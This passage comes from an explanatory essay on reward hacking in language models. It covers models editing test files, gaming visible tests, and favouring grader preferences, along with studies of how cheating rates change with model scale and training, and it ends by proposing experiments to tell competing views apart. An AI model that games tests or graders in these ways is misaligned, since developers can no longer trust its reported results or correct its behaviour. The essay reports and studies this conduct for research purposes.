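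In training, doubling the number of rollouts per step also doubles an exploit's exposure, making the model more likely to learn it. But exposure alone wasn't enough on easy mathematics problems, where honest answers earned most of the rewards. Once training is finished, more attempts raise the chance of seeing at least one cheat but don't change the rate of cheating. If a model edits the test file in one run out of 1,000, 1,000 runs give a 63% chance of at least one edit. More runs make no difference if the model never edits the file.

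A search that reasons about its target can strengthen the discovery claim far more. Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw because working out the required number of slices is much easier than hitting it by chance. Such a search also gives better evidence about whether flaws exist, since it finds some that simpler searches miss.

Reasoning ability also contributes to exploitation, because some exploits take skill. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that models from before 2024 couldn't have managed many recent exploits even if they had tried. It predicts that the rate of a difficult exploit will jump when models become capable of it, but leaves open how the rate changes after that.

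Stronger optimization could make a model more or less likely to exploit flaws in its safeguards. A more capable model can cheat in more ways and may be better at avoiding detection. But it also succeeds honestly more often, so it gains less by cheating, and it can better infer what its developers meant. Even when a model is able to exploit a flaw, whether it does so depends on its incentives and on what it learned in training.

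Further reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the samples, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category and can change the model's dispositions directly. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this on versions of o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its capabilities.

At each point, the researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In one example, the first copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while EU law requires ordinary loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used list comprehensions and subtracted the second rate from the first. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the difference would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing two copies cancels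 out any general preference the model has for one style.

The model increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed. This is better evidence about disposition than most cheating rates, because the documents described the grader's preferences to every version, so later versions didn't score higher merely by discovering them. But choosing a style that a grader prefers is much milder than exploiting a flaw, and the result comes from one training run. More training can move a model towards its grader's preferences, but different training might not.

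### What rising capability has done so far

Beigi and colleagues trained models of different sizes in the same coding environment with flawed tests. By the end of training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, cheated 8% of the time. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, cheated 45% to 50% of the time. The larger models also understood the flawed tests better. They scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on questions about whether a program was wrong and why the tests would still pass it, compared with 0.10 for the small model.

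In this environment, larger models cheated much more under the same kind of training. But the models had to discover the cheats themselves, and the small model may have cheated less because it didn't find or understand them. Models may also understand how to cheat without doing it. In the same experiments, models with additional training to follow instructions seemed to understand the tests better, but their safety training partly kept them from exploiting that knowledge.

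The results of *SpecBench* (2026) suggest the opposite. Its agents build software from a written specification and can see one set of tests but not another. An agent that games the visible tests will do well on those and worse on the hidden ones. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests. The drop on the hidden tests was smaller for stronger models, but it never disappeared.

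This fits Pope's expectation that better models will generalize more as their developers intended. But the drop measures poor engineering as well as cheating. A weak model may honestly try to build the whole program but produce something that works only in the cases it could test. *SpecBench* also measures capability with a general knowledge test, which it calls a coarse proxy.

Other comparisons disagree too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman found no cheating by Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 88.5% and 86.2% of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and cheated 0.9% of the time. But IBM Research reports that exploits in its games became more frequent as models became more capable.

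MIRI calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites a report by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The trend was the same on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Each exception is one developer's models, which suggests that training methods can outweigh capability. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in their training, architecture and prompts.

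### Observations that would separate the two views

Both sides can accept that stronger models will find more flaws, so evidence that they do wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about how often a model will use a flaw it already knows about. The most useful experiment would measure that rate in increasingly capable models trained with the same methods.

Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, with the same graders and the same reinforcement learning. They would then tell every model about a particular loophole, such as the editable test file, so that the result couldn't depend on which models discover it on their own. They would also have to choose each model's tasks so that all the models have about the same success rate when they work honestly. Otherwise some models would have more to gain from the loophole.

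The cheating rate should rise with model size if stronger optimization closes the gap, and fall or at least stay low if Pope is right about pretraining. Existing studies meet only some of the conditions needed to test these predictions. Beigi and colleagues kept the training environment the same but left the models to discover the exploits. Hu and colleagues showed each model the same cheats, but the models came from different developers and had different training.

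A second experiment could use many separately trained models and a varied set of known flaws to test whether the same disposition leads a model to use different flaws. If each flaw has its own disposition, a model's use of one flaw should do little to predict its use of the others, and that result would support the argument from numbers. If one disposition governs them all, some models should use nearly every flaw and the rest almost none, which would limit the argument.

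The repairs developers already make offer another test. Fixing a flaw should lower a model's overall cheating rate and keep it down if the model cheats only because of that flaw, but a model with a general tendency to look for loopholes should start exploiting other flaws. Both have happened, since simple repairs removed most of the cheating in Thaman's benchmark, while OpenAI's models found a new way to use the management system within days of the patch. To learn which outcome becomes more common as models grow more capable, researchers would have to repair the same flaws for models of different strengths and keep measuring long enough for new exploits to appear.
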